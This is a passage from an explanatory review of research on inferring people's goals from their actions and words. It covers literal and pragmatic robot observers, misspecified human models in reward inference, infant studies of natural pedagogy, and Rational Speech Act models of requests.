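| Wants A, both models | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Wants B, accurate model | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Wants B, inaccurate model | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The accurate model matches the observed frequencies exactly, and makes the nine choices four times as probable as the inaccurate model does. Now let an observer use each model to infer what people want, starting from even odds. With either model, left means A and right means B, so only the three people who took the middle matter. The accurate model is undecided about each of them, so the probability it gives to all three true goals is (1/2)³, or 1/8. The inaccurate model is 2/3 sure that each of them wants B, which is right for two of the three, so its figure is (1/3) × (2/3)², or 4/27. That is higher than 1/8, so the worse predictor makes the better inferences. (The paper prints the last exponent as 3, which would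 reverse the result, but its own table of probabilities gives 2.)

The inaccurate model makes better inferences because its error cancels another one, the observer's starting assumption that people are equally likely to want A or B. In fact, twice as many people want B. If the observer started with the right odds, the accurate model would make better inferences.

Even with the right prior, a model can also predict behaviour well but infer goals badly if it is accurate about details that don't help identify the goal. Suppose 99% of people in a kitchen reach with their right hand, and 80% reach towards the cupboard they want. A model that captures the hand preference but treats both directions as equally likely will predict reaches quite well, but it can't be used to infer which cupboard anyone wants. If it instead captures the direction and treats both hands as equally likely, it will predict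 reaches less well but identify the right cupboard 80% of the time. In the tile task, a model could similarly become much better at predicting behaviour by capturing how often people retrace their steps, and still be wrong about what the retracing shows.

Milli and Dragan suggest choosing models by how well they infer goals, though the calculation is harder because it has to consider every possible goal each time. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes a similar approach, training a system to infer rewards directly from behaviour using tasks where the reward is already known. The system needs no formula for how people act, but it could still infer the wrong rewards if the people in its training examples were teaching and its later users weren't.

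### How much a wrong model matters

An observer can misjudge how rational people are, as well as whether they are teaching. Chan, Critch and Dragan, in *Human irrationality* (2021), simulated people with various biases. One simulated person is short-sighted and heads for a nearby reward because a larger one is too far off for them to consider. An observer who assumes noisy rationality concludes that the distant reward can't be much larger. Across the simulations, this kind of mistake did far more harm than the biases themselves, which sometimes even helped an observer who knew about them.

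An observer can also be wrong about what the person could have done instead. If a shopper buys peanuts because the cashews have sold out, a robot that thinks cashews were available will conclude that the shopper prefers peanuts. Freedman, Shah and Dragan, in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), found that some mistakes of this kind are much more harmful than others, so a designer may be able to err on the safer side. Milli and Dragan make the same kind of argument for literal reading. A pragmatic observer is especially vulnerable to this mistake because it draws conclusions from what the actor didn't do. If the walker never noticed the path across the grass, the observer can't infer anything from their not taking it.

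Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, ask how accurate the observer's model of a person needs to be. They first prove that in tasks with continuous actions, such as steering, even an arbitrarily small error in predicting a person's behavior can lead the observer to infer a badly wrong reward. The proof relies on a contrived person who departs from the model at precisely the actions the observer sees.

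Their second result rules out such people by assuming, roughly, that once increasing a reward makes an action less likely, increasing it further doesn't make the action more likely again. The expected error in the inferred reward is then at most a constant times the error in the model, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is compatible with Milli and Dragan's example, because a model that predicts better has a lower limit on its inference error but can still infer the reward less accurately than another model.

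Hong and colleagues also collected flights from ten people playing a spacecraft-landing game. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The observer's estimate of the intended landing site improved as the researchers changed its model of the pilot from near-perfect to more like the human players. This is encouraging, but the pilot in this test was a program trained to imitate all ten players together, so the test left out the individual differences that hurt the pragmatic robot in the tile simulations. In a later talk, *Optimized Misalignment*, Dragan called noisy rationality completely wrong as a description of people, though sometimes useful, and said that better human models would probably lead to better estimates of what people want.

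*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives exact conditions for how far behaviour can depart from the assumed model before the error in the inferred reward passes a chosen limit. A designer would still have to find out how far real users depart from the model.

### A robot that can't take a hint

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show that literal reading can leave a person with no way to correct a robot's first impression. Milli and Dragan's ranking doesn't capture this risk.

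In their example, two blocks are already stacked. A person places a third block and the robot places a fourth. The person wants one of two shapes. The wide shape needs both new blocks at the side, while the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. Each correctly placed block earns a point and each wrong one loses a point.

Suppose the person wants the wide shape, but the robot starts out 80% sure that she wants the tall one. She puts her block at the side. Someone who wanted the tall shape could place either block first, and so would also start at the side half the time. If the robot's initial belief in the wide shape is b, a literal robot's belief after her move is at most 2b / (1 + b). Here that is at most 33%, so the robot puts its block on top and completes the tall shape. If she had put her block on top, the robot would have completed the tall shape by putting its own at the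 side. Whenever b is below one third, the robot will complete the tall shape whichever move she makes.

A pragmatic robot reasons that someone who wanted the tall shape would have put her block on top, because even a literal robot would then have finished it correctly. It concludes from a block at the side that she wants the wide shape. If she is perfectly rational, the pragmatic robot becomes certain of this whatever its initial belief, unless it had already ruled that shape out. The hint takes her no extra effort, because she needs a block at the side anyway.

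We can work out the average payoffs when one person in five wants the wide shape:

| | Pragmatic robot | Literal robot |
|---|---|---|
| Person who teaches | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Person only doing the task | 1.2 | 1.6 |

These results fit Milli and Dragan's ranking. The pragmatic robot does worst with people who aren't teaching, because half of those who want the tall shape start at the side and get the wrong shape. It does better on average than the literal robot only if more than half of people teach. But the literal robot's 1.6 comes from always building the tall shape, so the one person in five who wants the wide shape never gets it.

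Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that the pragmatic robot gives people more control even when its model of them is wrong. This is convincing if people get another try, because someone who wanted the tall shape and got the wide one can put her block on top next time, while someone who wanted the wide shape from a literal robot has nothing else to try. The argument is weaker if the robot carries its belief over from one attempt to the next. A literal robot that did this would be 33% sure of the wide shape after her first block at the side, 50% sure after the second and 67% after the third, so it would build that shape by the third attempt at the latest.

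Their result also depends on people being very rational, and they didn't test it on anyone. By their formulas, if the imagined literal robot and the person both choose with a temperature of one, the pragmatic robot assigns the wide shape a probability of only 31% after seeing a block at the side, so it builds the tall one too. If the person's temperature is 0.2, that probability is 71%.

### People who change and robots that hedge

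In Milli and Dragan's ranking, the teacher has adapted to the literal robot (R0), but nobody has adapted to the pragmatic one (R1). Suppose people end up behaving like H1 with the literal robot, and H2 is a person who does at least as well with the pragmatic robot as H1 does. Then U(H2, R1) ≥ U(H1, R1) ≥ U(H1, R0), so the pragmatic robot is at least as good once people have adapted to whichever robot they have.

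Whether people adapt like this is uncertain. In Malik and colleagues' small cooking study, many people said they behaved much the same with both robots. Milli and Dragan suggest that simpler robots might be easier to teach, and teaching a robot does require some idea of what it will conclude. Inference is also harder while people are still adapting. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that most work on inferring rewards from imperfect people assumes their behaviour doesn't change over time.

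Designers can also train people to fit the model. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) had people compare short routes that a vehicle took around a grid. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a system on people's judgements of its behaviour.) One common model assumes people prefer the route that collects more points. Another assumes they prefer the route with better decisions, even if most of the reward comes later. Training people to judge by either standard made their choices fit the matching model better. In a different game, newly trained people who had learned to count points still fitted their model better than untrained people did, but those who had learned to judge decisions didn't.

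A closer fit didn't always produce better learning. In the original game, people trained to count points became more predictable, but the algorithm learned comparatively poor reward functions from their choices. Each group had only ten people, but the result matches Milli and Dragan's warning that predicting people's behavior better doesn't guarantee inferring their goals better.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also cite studies in which people changed their answers because they believed a system would learn from them, sometimes overriding their own judgement to teach it a norm. An algorithm that treats such answers as plain reports of what people prefer doesn't account for their attempt to teach.

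An observer doesn't have to commit to one model. In *Enabling Robots to Infer How End-Users Teach and Learn Through Human-Robot Interaction*, Losey and O'Malley (2019) point out that robots usually assume everyone interacts in the same way, and propose that the robot infer each person's strategy. Even knowing only what proportion of people teach can help. In the grass example, if 60% of people teach, the literal and pragmatic observers both have an average penalty of 0.100. An observer who uses the formula for mixed groups concludes that there is a 1/6 chance the grass is allowed, and its average penalty is 0.083. But this observer knows exactly how both kinds of people behave, and the mixture didn't help in the tile data, where nobody knew that. Observers may also be slow to drop an assumption that isn't working. In *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026), language models kept favouring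 readings that fitted the context even when the speaker was being literal.

### More than eight possibilities

The tile robots had to choose among eight reward functions, and the grass and block examples have two possibilities each. In a larger task, a person can't single out a goal with one well-chosen move, and a designer can't easily write down how people will behave. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained an assistant to help people build houses from blocks in Minecraft, a task with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals.

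They compared eight models of the human builder. Some assumed that people choose actions to maximise reward. Others imitated recordings of five people building houses, half the time alone and half with an experienced player helping. A third kind combined imitation with planning. This table shows one model of each kind. The error is cross-entropy, so lower is better.

| Model | Error in predicting people building alone | Share of the house built in 20 minutes |
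|---|---|---|
| Reward-maximising, with some noise | 12.23 | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 71% |
| Imitation with planning | 1.98 | 91% |
| Real people | – | 95% |

The reward-maximising builder was much faster than people and predicted them badly. The imitator predicted individual actions best, but its small errors accumulated and it often failed to finish. Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant on each model and tested it with the others. The models that combined imitation with planning predicted people slightly less well than pure imitation did, but here, too, these less predictive models seemed to produce the best assistants.

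People rated the final assistant 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. It also learned from corrections: when it had built a wall too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't specify whether the assistant should treat people as teachers. Their model of human behavior could capture some teaching from the recordings if the builders had done any, and it could also represent a mixture of different people because it took account of a player's earlier moves. But they didn't compare a literal version of the assistant with a pragmatic one, so the experiment doesn't show which works better at this scale.

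## How a learner detects that it is being taught

An observer would do better if it could tell, case by case, whether someone was trying to inform it. Otherwise it may miss hints by reading everyone literally, or act on hints that nobody gave by treating everyone as a teacher. People seem to use two kinds of evidence to tell the difference. The first is a signal that has no other purpose, such as making eye contact with the learner or calling their name. The second is an action that would make little sense unless the actor wanted somebody to see it.

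### Eye contact, a special voice and taking turns

Csibra and Gergely argue in *Natural pedagogy* (2009) that infants come prepared for the first kind of evidence. On their theory, infants notice ostensive cues, expect the adult to then refer to something, and treat what they learn as general knowledge. If someone shows you how to open a milk carton, you learn how to open that kind of carton without seeing others first. They suggest that this ability evolved when people began using tools to make other tools, because a novice who only watched could no longer work out what each step was for.

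*Meaning as mentalization* lists three cues that infants may recognise from the age of about four or five months: eye contact, infant-directed speech and contingent response, in which the adult reacts in turn to what the infant does. Even newborns prefer faces that look straight at them, but not if the faces are upside down. At four months, infants' brains respond to a smile with raised eyebrows in the same way as to eye contact, but only if the person smiling has already looked at them. Infants seem to recognise turn-taking as a cue even when they aren't part of the exchange. In *Communicative mind-reading in preverbal infants*, 13-month-olds watched two agents take turns producing unfamiliar sequences of signals, and treated the exchange as one agent informing the other.

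Csibra and Gergely's evidence that infants expect an adult to refer to something comes mostly from studies of gaze. Senju and Csibra (2008) found that six-month-olds followed the gaze of a woman on a screen to a toy only if she had first made eye contact or greeted them in infant-directed speech. In another experiment, a person greeted eight-month-olds and then looked behind one of two barriers, and the infants expected to find an object there. By 13 months, infants who heard the person say "A spoon!" expected a spoon in particular. They didn't if a man was pointing and the voice was a woman's, so they weren't just combining whatever cues were present.

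The boldest claim is that infants assume that what they are shown is generally true. When an adult reacts with pleasure or disgust to an object, 18-month-olds who are merely watching seem to conclude that this person likes or dislikes it. If the adult addresses them first, they expect other people to feel the same way. (Csibra and Gergely cite a conference poster for this result.) Being addressed also changes what nine-month-olds remember about an object. After seeing someone reach for it, they noticed if it had moved while out of sight but not if a different object had replaced it. After someone addressed them and pointed at it, they noticed the replacement but not the move. This fits the claim, because an object's appearance helps an infant recognise others of its kind, while its location at one moment usually doesn't.

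This bias could explain the A-not-B error. An experimenter repeatedly hides a toy in place A, lets the infant find it, and then hides it in place B in full view. Infants of about eight to ten months often keep searching at A. Jean Piaget, who described the error, used the task to study whether infants understand that hidden objects still exist. Topál and colleagues (2008) noticed that experimenters usually make eye contact and talk to the infant while hiding the toy. When they removed these cues, infants made the error much less often. On this account, the infant mistakes the hiding game for a lesson that toys like this one belong in A.

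Older children also consider what an adult would have a reason to show them. If an adult makes a toy mouse hop across a table into a house, toddlers tend to put the mouse in the house without the hopping. Southgate and colleagues found that toddlers copied the hopping more often if the adult first told them that the mouse lived in the house. They already knew where the mouse was going, so the hopping had to be the new information.

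### Does eye contact mean anything to an infant?

Eye contact might have these effects simply because it makes infants pay attention. Szufnarowska, Rohlfing and colleagues tested this in *Is ostension any more than attention?* (2014) by showing 22 six-month-olds videos of a woman sitting between two toys. Before turning to one of the toys, she looked at the infant, nodded with her eyes down, nodded while looking at the infant, shivered with her eyes down, or did nothing in particular.

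The infants followed her gaze after eye contact and after the shiver, but not when she had done nothing. The results for the two kinds of nod fell just short of statistical significance. The infants had also looked at her head for about 1.2 seconds when she did nothing and about 1.5 seconds in each of the other conditions. Szufnarowska and colleagues conclude that anything a person does to attract attention will lead an infant to follow their gaze, and that one of the central claims of natural pedagogy is false.

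They also explain why the 2008 experiment suggested the opposite. To attract attention without eye contact, Senju and Csibra had covered the woman's face with an animation. The animation may have drawn the infants' attention away from her, or confused them when it disappeared.

The shivering result is good evidence against the claim that six-month-olds follow gaze only when someone addresses them, though it comes from a small group and one-tailed tests. The paper's effect sizes are also about twice what the usual formula for such tests gives. The result doesn't show whether infants draw more general conclusions after eye contact, because the infants had nothing to learn about the toys.

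Later evidence on gaze is mixed. The review *Gaze following* cites a study in which six-month-olds followed gaze with and without ostensive cues, and another in which infants followed gaze more readily when they were more aroused. *Learning Process of Gaze Following* describes a replication of Senju and Csibra's result with five- to seven-month-olds in Vanuatu. The replication makes Western parenting an unlikely explanation but doesn't show why eye contact works. *Do the Eyes Have It?*, a systematic review, found only a few studies that compared eye gaze directly with other ways of attracting attention, and their results were inconsistent.

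The psychologist Cecilia Heyes has questioned the evidence for the theory as a whole. *The cultural evolution of teaching*, which takes up her critique, points out that infants don't consistently prefer direct gaze to averted gaze. It favours the view that infants are open to teaching because they are generally sociable, rather than because they inherit specific dispositions for being taught.

The A-not-B error is harder to explain by attention alone. *Do ostensive verbal signals have a unique importance when communicating with dogs?* sets out the reasoning for dogs, but it applies to infants too. If ostensive cues only sharpen attention, they should help the learner find the reward in both places. If they convey a rule about where to search, they should make the learner keep searching in the old place, as they seem to do with infants. Attention could still explain the error, since an infant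 who is gazing at a friendly face may not be watching where the toy goes.

*Investigating the social environment of the A‐not‐B search task* found that subtle changes in where the experimenter looked affected infants' searching. When the experimenter's gaze gave clearer guidance, infants made the A-not-B error moderately less often on the first B trial. This supports the idea that infants are reading the experimenter, but the effect is smaller than it should be if misreading were the only cause of the error.

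It is also unclear how infants biased towards general knowledge could learn from an adult where their shoes are. Gergely replies, in *György Gergely on genericity*, that infants use communication to learn about the present situation as well as general facts. But the nine-month-olds who had seen someone point at an object seemed to ignore its location completely, even though the pointing had picked it out by location.

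The dispute matters to anyone building a learner on these lines. If the critics are right, eye contact directs an infant's attention, but the infant still has to work out from what happens next whether it is being taught.

### Movements that serve no outside purpose

People can recognise an unfamiliar gesture as a gesture even if the person making it doesn't look at them. Royka, Chen and colleagues (2022) propose in *People infer communicative action through an expectation for efficient communication* that they do this by asking what the movement could achieve in the physical world. If someone with an ordinary goal would hardly ever move that way, the movement is probably a message, and the sooner this becomes clear, the more communicative the movement should look. Repeating a movement is an easy way to make this clear, since someone with an ordinary goal wouldn't need to, for example, carry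 a cup to the sink and back three times.

In their first experiment, people watched a dot that represented an anthropologist walking around an island. They rated how likely it was that she was signalling to a helicopter overhead. The researchers scored each path by how much of it was unnecessary:

rarity = 1 − (shortest distance from start to end / distance actually walked)

A straight walk scores 0, a walk twice as long as necessary scores 0.5, and a walk that ends where it began scores 1. The correlation between this score and the average ratings was 0.80 in the first group of 30 people and 0.87 in a second. In another experiment, retracing a path also raised the ratings, although the total distance stayed the same.

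An obstacle can explain a twisting path. When the researchers drew lakes on either side of the same paths, so that the anthropologist had no other route, the average rating fell from 4.6 to 3.0 on a seven-point scale. People were therefore judging the paths by their purpose as well as their shape. *Movement as a message*, an earlier paper by Royka, Aboody and Jara-Ettinger, also tested whether people were just reacting to complicated shapes, and found that their judgements depended on how efficient the movement was.

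Excess length is a crude measure, because people also wander while looking for something. Royka and colleagues therefore adapted inverse planning to calculate how well any physical goal could explain each path. The model's scores correlated with people's ratings at 0.77. The model scored paths that retraced themselves as less communicative than people did, and paths that meandered in one general direction as more communicative. Without those two kinds of path, the correlation rose to 0.90. This fits the idea that it matters how quickly a path rules out an ordinary errand, since doubling back does so almost at once, while a meandering walk could still be an errand for some time.

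The researchers then filmed a woman, with her eyes out of the frame, who stopped stirring a bowl to make another movement, such as wiping her hands. In the "rare" versions she made a similar movement in a place where it couldn't achieve anything, and in the "repetitive" versions she made the ordinary movement three times. People in three places compared each version with the ordinary movement and chose which one was communicative. Guessing would be right half the time.

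| Group | Chose the rare movement | Chose the repeated movement |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 84% | 91% |
| San Borja, a town in Bolivia | 61% | 76% |
| Tsimane', who farm and forage in the Bolivian Amazon | 56% | 63% |

The Tsimane' figures are for the same videos that the other two groups saw. All three groups leaned the same way, but the Tsimane' only slightly. Royka and colleagues suggest that people less used to experiments may show a weaker effect, or that the groups may have understood the task differently. A less direct question gave a clearer result. In 79% of trials with a movement that was both rare and repeated, Tsimane' participants said that somebody else must be in the room. In 68% of trials with an ordinary movement, they said that the woman was alone.

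These findings complicate the shivering experiment. Szufnarowska and colleagues chose the shiver because it isn't a conventional way to address anyone, but in the videos it consisted of small, rapid, repeated movements of the head from side to side. An adult might well take these for a signal, but a six-month-old might not. Nobody knows how early people start to reason in this way.

### When pointlessness isn't enough

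A movement can be so pointless that it no longer looks like a message. In *Communicating through Acting* (2025), Gong, Jiang and colleagues showed 30 students one-second videos of a woman miming everyday actions, such as twisting a puzzle cube. Her movements were the same each time, but the object was in her hand, on the table in front of her, or missing. If people interpret any action that can't achieve anything as a message, the video with no object should look at least as communicative as the one with the object on the table.

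| Where the object was | How communicative the action looked (1–7) | Viewers who correctly identified the action |
|---|---|---|
| In her hand | 4.23 | 98% |
| On the table | 5.29 | 85% |
| Missing | 3.87 | 42% |

With the cube on the table, viewers could see both that she was miming a twist and that she wasn't twisting anything. Without the cube, many had no idea what she was doing. Gong and colleagues conclude that people need to recognise the practical action before they can see it as a message. But the students decided for themselves what "communicative" meant, so some may have rated how well the mime got its meaning across instead of whether she was trying to tell them something. Royka and colleagues' participants didn't have this difficulty, because a cover story had told them that the person would sometimes communicate in unfamiliar gestures.

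An observer who looks only for wasted effort will also miss messages conveyed by efficient actions. Royka, Török and Jara-Ettinger propose in *Guiding Inference* that people can signal their intentions with such actions. On Ho and colleagues' small grid, for example, the more revealing route was as short as the other one. An action can also be both useful and communicative, as when someone hammers in a nail in front of an apprentice, who may be watching both a shelf being put up and a lesson. Royka and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments treated these purposes as alternatives.

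People sometimes exploit the ambiguity. Someone who scratches an eye with their middle finger has made an offensive gesture that they can deny.

### How sure should the learner be?

Suppose that a cook reaches for a jar and her hand makes a loop on the way. The learner thinks beforehand that there is a 0.2 chance that she is showing them something. If she is showing, she makes a loop with probability 0.4, and if she is only doing the task, with probability 0.02. Bayes' rule gives:

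P(showing | loop) = (0.4 × 0.2) / (0.4 × 0.2 + 0.02 × 0.8) = 0.08 / 0.096 = 0.83

A loop is strong evidence that the cook is teaching, because it is 20 times more likely if she is. But even a cook who is teaching usually doesn't make one, so a straight reach only lowers the probability that she is teaching from 20% to 13%.

The learner's conclusion also depends on how likely they thought communication was at the start. Royka and colleagues told people to expect communication in about half the videos. Someone who started at 50% would be 95% sure after a single loop, so the participants may have been quicker to see messages than they would be in a kitchen.

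An ostensive cue can raise the starting probability before the learner considers the movement. If the cook is four times as likely to glance at the learner when she is teaching as when she isn't, a glance raises the probability from 20% to 50%, and a loop after the glance raises it to 95%. This works whether infants are born with a special response to eye contact or people learn from experience what usually follows it. The calculation assumes that the glance and the loop are separate pieces of evidence. If something startles the cook, making her look up and her hand jerk, the learner has counted one event twice.

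### What the learner stops looking for

A learner who concludes that someone is teaching can also learn from what that person leaves out. Suppose a child thinks a toy is equally likely to have one function or several. If an adult makes it squeak by accident, the child learns nothing about other functions, because the accident was equally likely either way. But suppose a teacher who knew of several functions would show just one of them 20% of the time. A child who sees a teacher show the squeak and stop should then lower the chance of further functions from 50% to about 17%.

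Bonawitz and colleagues (2011) found that children who have been taught do act as though there were less to discover. According to the summary in *Teaching in hunter–gatherer infancy*, children whose teacher had demonstrated one function of a toy played almost exclusively with that function, while children who had seen no demonstration were more likely to find the others.

In *Pedagogy Does Not Necessarily Constrain Exploration*, Zsoldos and Király (2025) repeated part of this study with 148 Hungarian children aged four to six. Their toy had four functions, including a squeaking button and a periscope with a turtle inside. Some children watched an adult demonstrate a function. The adult then either said "This is how this toy can be played with!" or broke off to deal with something they had forgotten. Other children explored the toy until they found a function, and the adult either made the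 same remark about it or just said "Super." All the children then played with the toy alone.

| How the child met the first function | Different actions tried | Share of playtime spent on that function | Other functions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult demonstrated it as the way to play | 4.4 | 52% | 0.7 |
| Adult demonstrated it and was interrupted | 6.2 | 29% | 1.3 |
| Child found it, and adult called it the way to play | 5.8 | 53% | 1.1 |
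| Child found it, and adult said "Super" | 6.1 | 43% | 1.0 |

The children who received a complete demonstration tried significantly fewer actions than the rest. They also found fewer other functions, but that difference wasn't significant after the researchers corrected for two comparisons. An interrupted demonstration had no such effect, which makes sense if children treat an omission as evidence only when the teacher had a chance to say more.

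The children who had discovered the function themselves took the adult's remark seriously, since they spent about half their time on that function, but they also kept trying other things. The adult hadn't chosen which function they would see first, so seeing only one wasn't good evidence that there were no more. Some of the difference could also come from which children remained in the study. The researchers replaced ten children in the two exploring groups for being passive, mostly because they couldn't or wouldn't find a function unaided, compared with five in the two demonstration groups.

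Adults reason about omissions in a similar way. In *Pragmatics as Social Inference About Intentional Action* (2025), Bohn and Frank showed people a cartoon animal standing between two tables. One table held a single object, and the other held a second object of the same kind plus a different one. The animal turned to the table with two objects and asked for "the dax", a made-up word. If it had wanted the kind of object found on both tables, it could have made that clear by turning to the table with only that object, so the dax is probably the different one. In the first experiment, people chose the different object about 80% of the time, even when the animal said nothing and only looked or pointed.

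The inference depends on the animal having had a choice. When a barrier hid the other table from the animal, people chose at about chance. Bohn and Frank also tested three situations in which the animal's movement wasn't part of an attempt to communicate. People then chose the different object 53% to 64% of the time, which wasn't good evidence that they were doing better than guessing. In the matching intentional conditions, they chose it 74% to 80% of the time.

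Being taught doesn't always make people generalise more widely. Zsoldos and Király describe an experiment by Xu and Tenenbaum in which a teacher applied a new word to three identical objects. Children took the word to cover only objects exactly like those. A teacher who meant a broader category would have chosen more varied examples. When children picked out three identical objects themselves, they treated the similarity as a coincidence and applied the word more broadly. The infants Csibra and Gergely describe extend a lesson to new people and objects, while these children limit the meaning of a word, but both assume that the teacher chose the evidence to fit the point.

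Teachers can also use their wording to control how strictly children follow a lesson. According to *A Diverse and Flexible Teaching Toolkit*, children are more likely to copy unnecessary steps if an adult says "this is how we do it" than if the adult says "this is how she always does it."

### Five unlikely demonstrations in a row

*Pedagogical Demonstrations and Pragmatic Learning in Artificial Tutor-Learner Interactions* (Caselles-Dupré, Chetouani and Sigaud, 2022) describes a learner that tries to detect teaching. A tutor picks two balls from a bucket of purple, orange and pink balls, with purple the most common. Picking orange then orange, or pink then orange, achieves the first of two goals. Orange then pink achieves both, and any other pair achieves neither. The learner has to work out which goal the tutor is demonstrating and how to reach it.

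The learner knows how common each colour is, so it can calculate how likely each demonstration would be if the tutor picked at random. If five demonstrations in a row are less likely than average, it infers that the tutor is avoiding purple on purpose and that purple balls therefore don't help with either goal.

Suppose 60% of the balls are purple, 20% orange and 20% pink, and the tutor puts each ball back after drawing it. There are nine possible ordered pairs, so their average probability is 1/9, or about 0.11. Two purple balls have a probability of 0.36, and each pair with one purple ball has a probability of 0.12. Only the four pairs without purple fall below the average, at 0.04 each. Somebody picking at random would draw one of those four pairs 16% of the time, and would do so five times in a row only about once in 9,500 attempts.

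The rule therefore rules out chance very well, but it doesn't distinguish a tutor who is teaching from one who only wants to reach the goals. Every pair that achieves a goal consists of orange and pink balls, so either tutor would avoid purple and trigger the rule after five successes. To detect teaching, the learner would have to look for something only a teacher would do, such as choosing pink then orange over orange then orange because a pink first ball already reveals the goal. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues' teaching tutor did favour that pair. Mistaking the other tutor for a teacher is harmless in their task, because purple balls are useless whatever the tutor intends. The learner did best when it used the rule with a teaching tutor.

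With people, the false alarm could do harm. Someone might keep dropping the purple balls because they are slippery, and so end up with five pairs of orange and pink. The learner would conclude that purple balls are useless, even though this person might have been trying to get one. The rule would also miss a teacher whose lesson was that purple balls work, because picking the most common colour never looks unusual.

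Clumsiness causes the same trouble for the learner in the kitchen. Suppose that one cook in ten is clumsy and, when only doing the task, makes a loop 40% of the time, as often as a cook who is teaching. A learner who allows for this should be 63% sure that the cook is teaching after one loop and 71% sure after two. Further loops barely change the figure, because a clumsy cook would make them just as often as a teaching one. A learner who had never considered clumsiness would be 83% sure after one loop and 99% sure after two.

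People can deal with this if they know the person they are watching. Jara-Ettinger's *Beyond rationality* reports that observers quickly learn someone's habitual movements and discount them when working out the person's goal. A learner who has seen this cook make loops when she thought she was alone can ignore the loops and watch for something the cook doesn't normally do, such as stopping with the jar in her hand and looking up.

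## Reading a request together with the actions around it

The cook who stops with a jar in her hand and looks up might then ask, "Can you pass me the lid?" If there are five lids on the counter, her words don't identify which one she means, but a helper who also looks at the jar can hand her the lid that fits. The jar alone wouldn't have shown that she wanted a lid.

To combine a request with the actions around it, an observer needs to estimate how likely a person with a given goal is to say particular words. Inverse planning already provides an estimate of how likely that person is to take particular actions.

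### What the speaker could have said

The most common way to make this estimate is the Rational Speech Acts model, which Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced in 2012. Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021), in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, explain its three steps:

1. A literal listener hears a word and considers everything it is true of equally likely.
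2. A speaker favours words that would lead this listener to the right conclusion.
3. A pragmatic listener uses Bayes' rule to work out what such a speaker probably meant.

The second and third steps are:

P_speaker(word | object) ∝ exp(α × (log P_literal(object | word) − cost of the word))

P_listener(object | word) ∝ P_speaker(word | object) × P(object)

If every word takes the speaker the same effort, the first formula has the same form as Ho and colleagues' 2016 formula for showing a task, and α again sets how consistently the speaker picks the best option.

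Suppose the objects are a blue square, a blue circle and a green square, and the speaker can use only one word. The table shows the results for α = 1.

| Word | Chance of the word if she means the blue square | If she means the blue circle | If she means the green square | What the pragmatic listener concludes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Blue" | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0 | 60% blue square, 40% blue circle |
| "Square" | 1/2 | 0 | 1/3 | 60% blue square, 40% green square |
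| "Circle" | 0 | 2/3 | 0 | Blue circle |
| "Green" | 0 | 0 | 2/3 | Green square |

A literal listener who hears "blue" is undecided between the two blue objects. A pragmatic listener leans towards the square, because a speaker who meant the circle could have said "circle", which is unambiguous. With α at three, the pragmatic listener is 82% sure of the square. *Colors in Context* (2017) states that the more reliably a speaker picks the best word, the more a listener should take any other word as a sign of a different object.

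The unsaid word is informative only if the speaker could easily have said it. If "circle" took her 0.69 more effort than the other words, perhaps because she was speaking a language she barely knew, she would use "blue" and "circle" equally often for the blue circle, and the listener would be undecided again.

The listener's prior expectations matter too. Suppose the listener thinks the speaker is three times as likely to want the blue circle as either of the other objects. After hearing "blue", the pragmatic listener is 67% sure that she means the circle. A listener who combined the same expectations with only the literal meaning of "blue" would be 75% sure. The pragmatic listener is less sure because the speaker could have said "circle" and didn't, but the prior expectation still makes the circle the more likely choice. In the kitchen, the jar in the cook's hand creates such an expectation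 about the lids.

### Words chosen for what the listener will do

The speaker in this model only wants the listener to believe the right thing, whereas someone making a request wants the listener to do something. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2021), in *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions*, simulated speakers with each aim. Their listener chooses one of three objects, whose colour and shape are each worth points. The speaker knows these values and can send one message about one feature, such as "green is worth 2", which may be false.

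One speaker wants the listener's beliefs to be accurate. Another tries to get the listener to choose the best object. A combined speaker considers how good each object is and how likely the listener is to choose it, then sends the message that should earn the listener the most points. The table gives averages over all 84 possible sets of three objects.

| Speaker's aim | True messages | Listener's points in the present choice | Listener's points across all possible choices |
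|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate beliefs | 100% | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| The best object | 33% | 1.18 | 0.49 |
| Combined | 36% | 1.28 | 0.52 |

The speaker who aims at accurate beliefs often mentions a feature that makes no difference to the choice. Speakers with other aims mention only relevant features but exaggerate their value. For example, circles are worth 1, but a speaker may say they are worth 2 if that gets the listener to pick the right object. A listener who remembers that claim will overrate circles later.

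When the speakers planned for all nine possible objects, the combined speaker told the truth 53% of the time instead of 36%, and the listener's points across all choices rose from 0.52 to 0.95. A combined speaker who always chose the best message for all nine told only the truth. So how far a listener can generalise from a message depends on which decisions the speaker had in mind. These results come only from simulations in which listeners believed whatever they heard. A listener who expected exaggeration might discount it.

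People can also influence a decision without providing any new facts. *Individual vs. Joint Perception* (Jiang, Stacy and colleagues, 2021) describes a young hunter who notices a broken stick and walks on. An experienced hunter then points at the same stick, and the young one realises that their prey has passed by. In the paper's model, the guide predicts what the hunter will do from the hunter's beliefs, but judges the outcome using her own better information. The value of pointing is how much it improves that outcome. In simulated hunts, a guide who could only point at things the hunter had already observed still improved the hunter's results, except when the task was too easy or too hard for the guide to help.

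### A plan for two, summarised in a sentence

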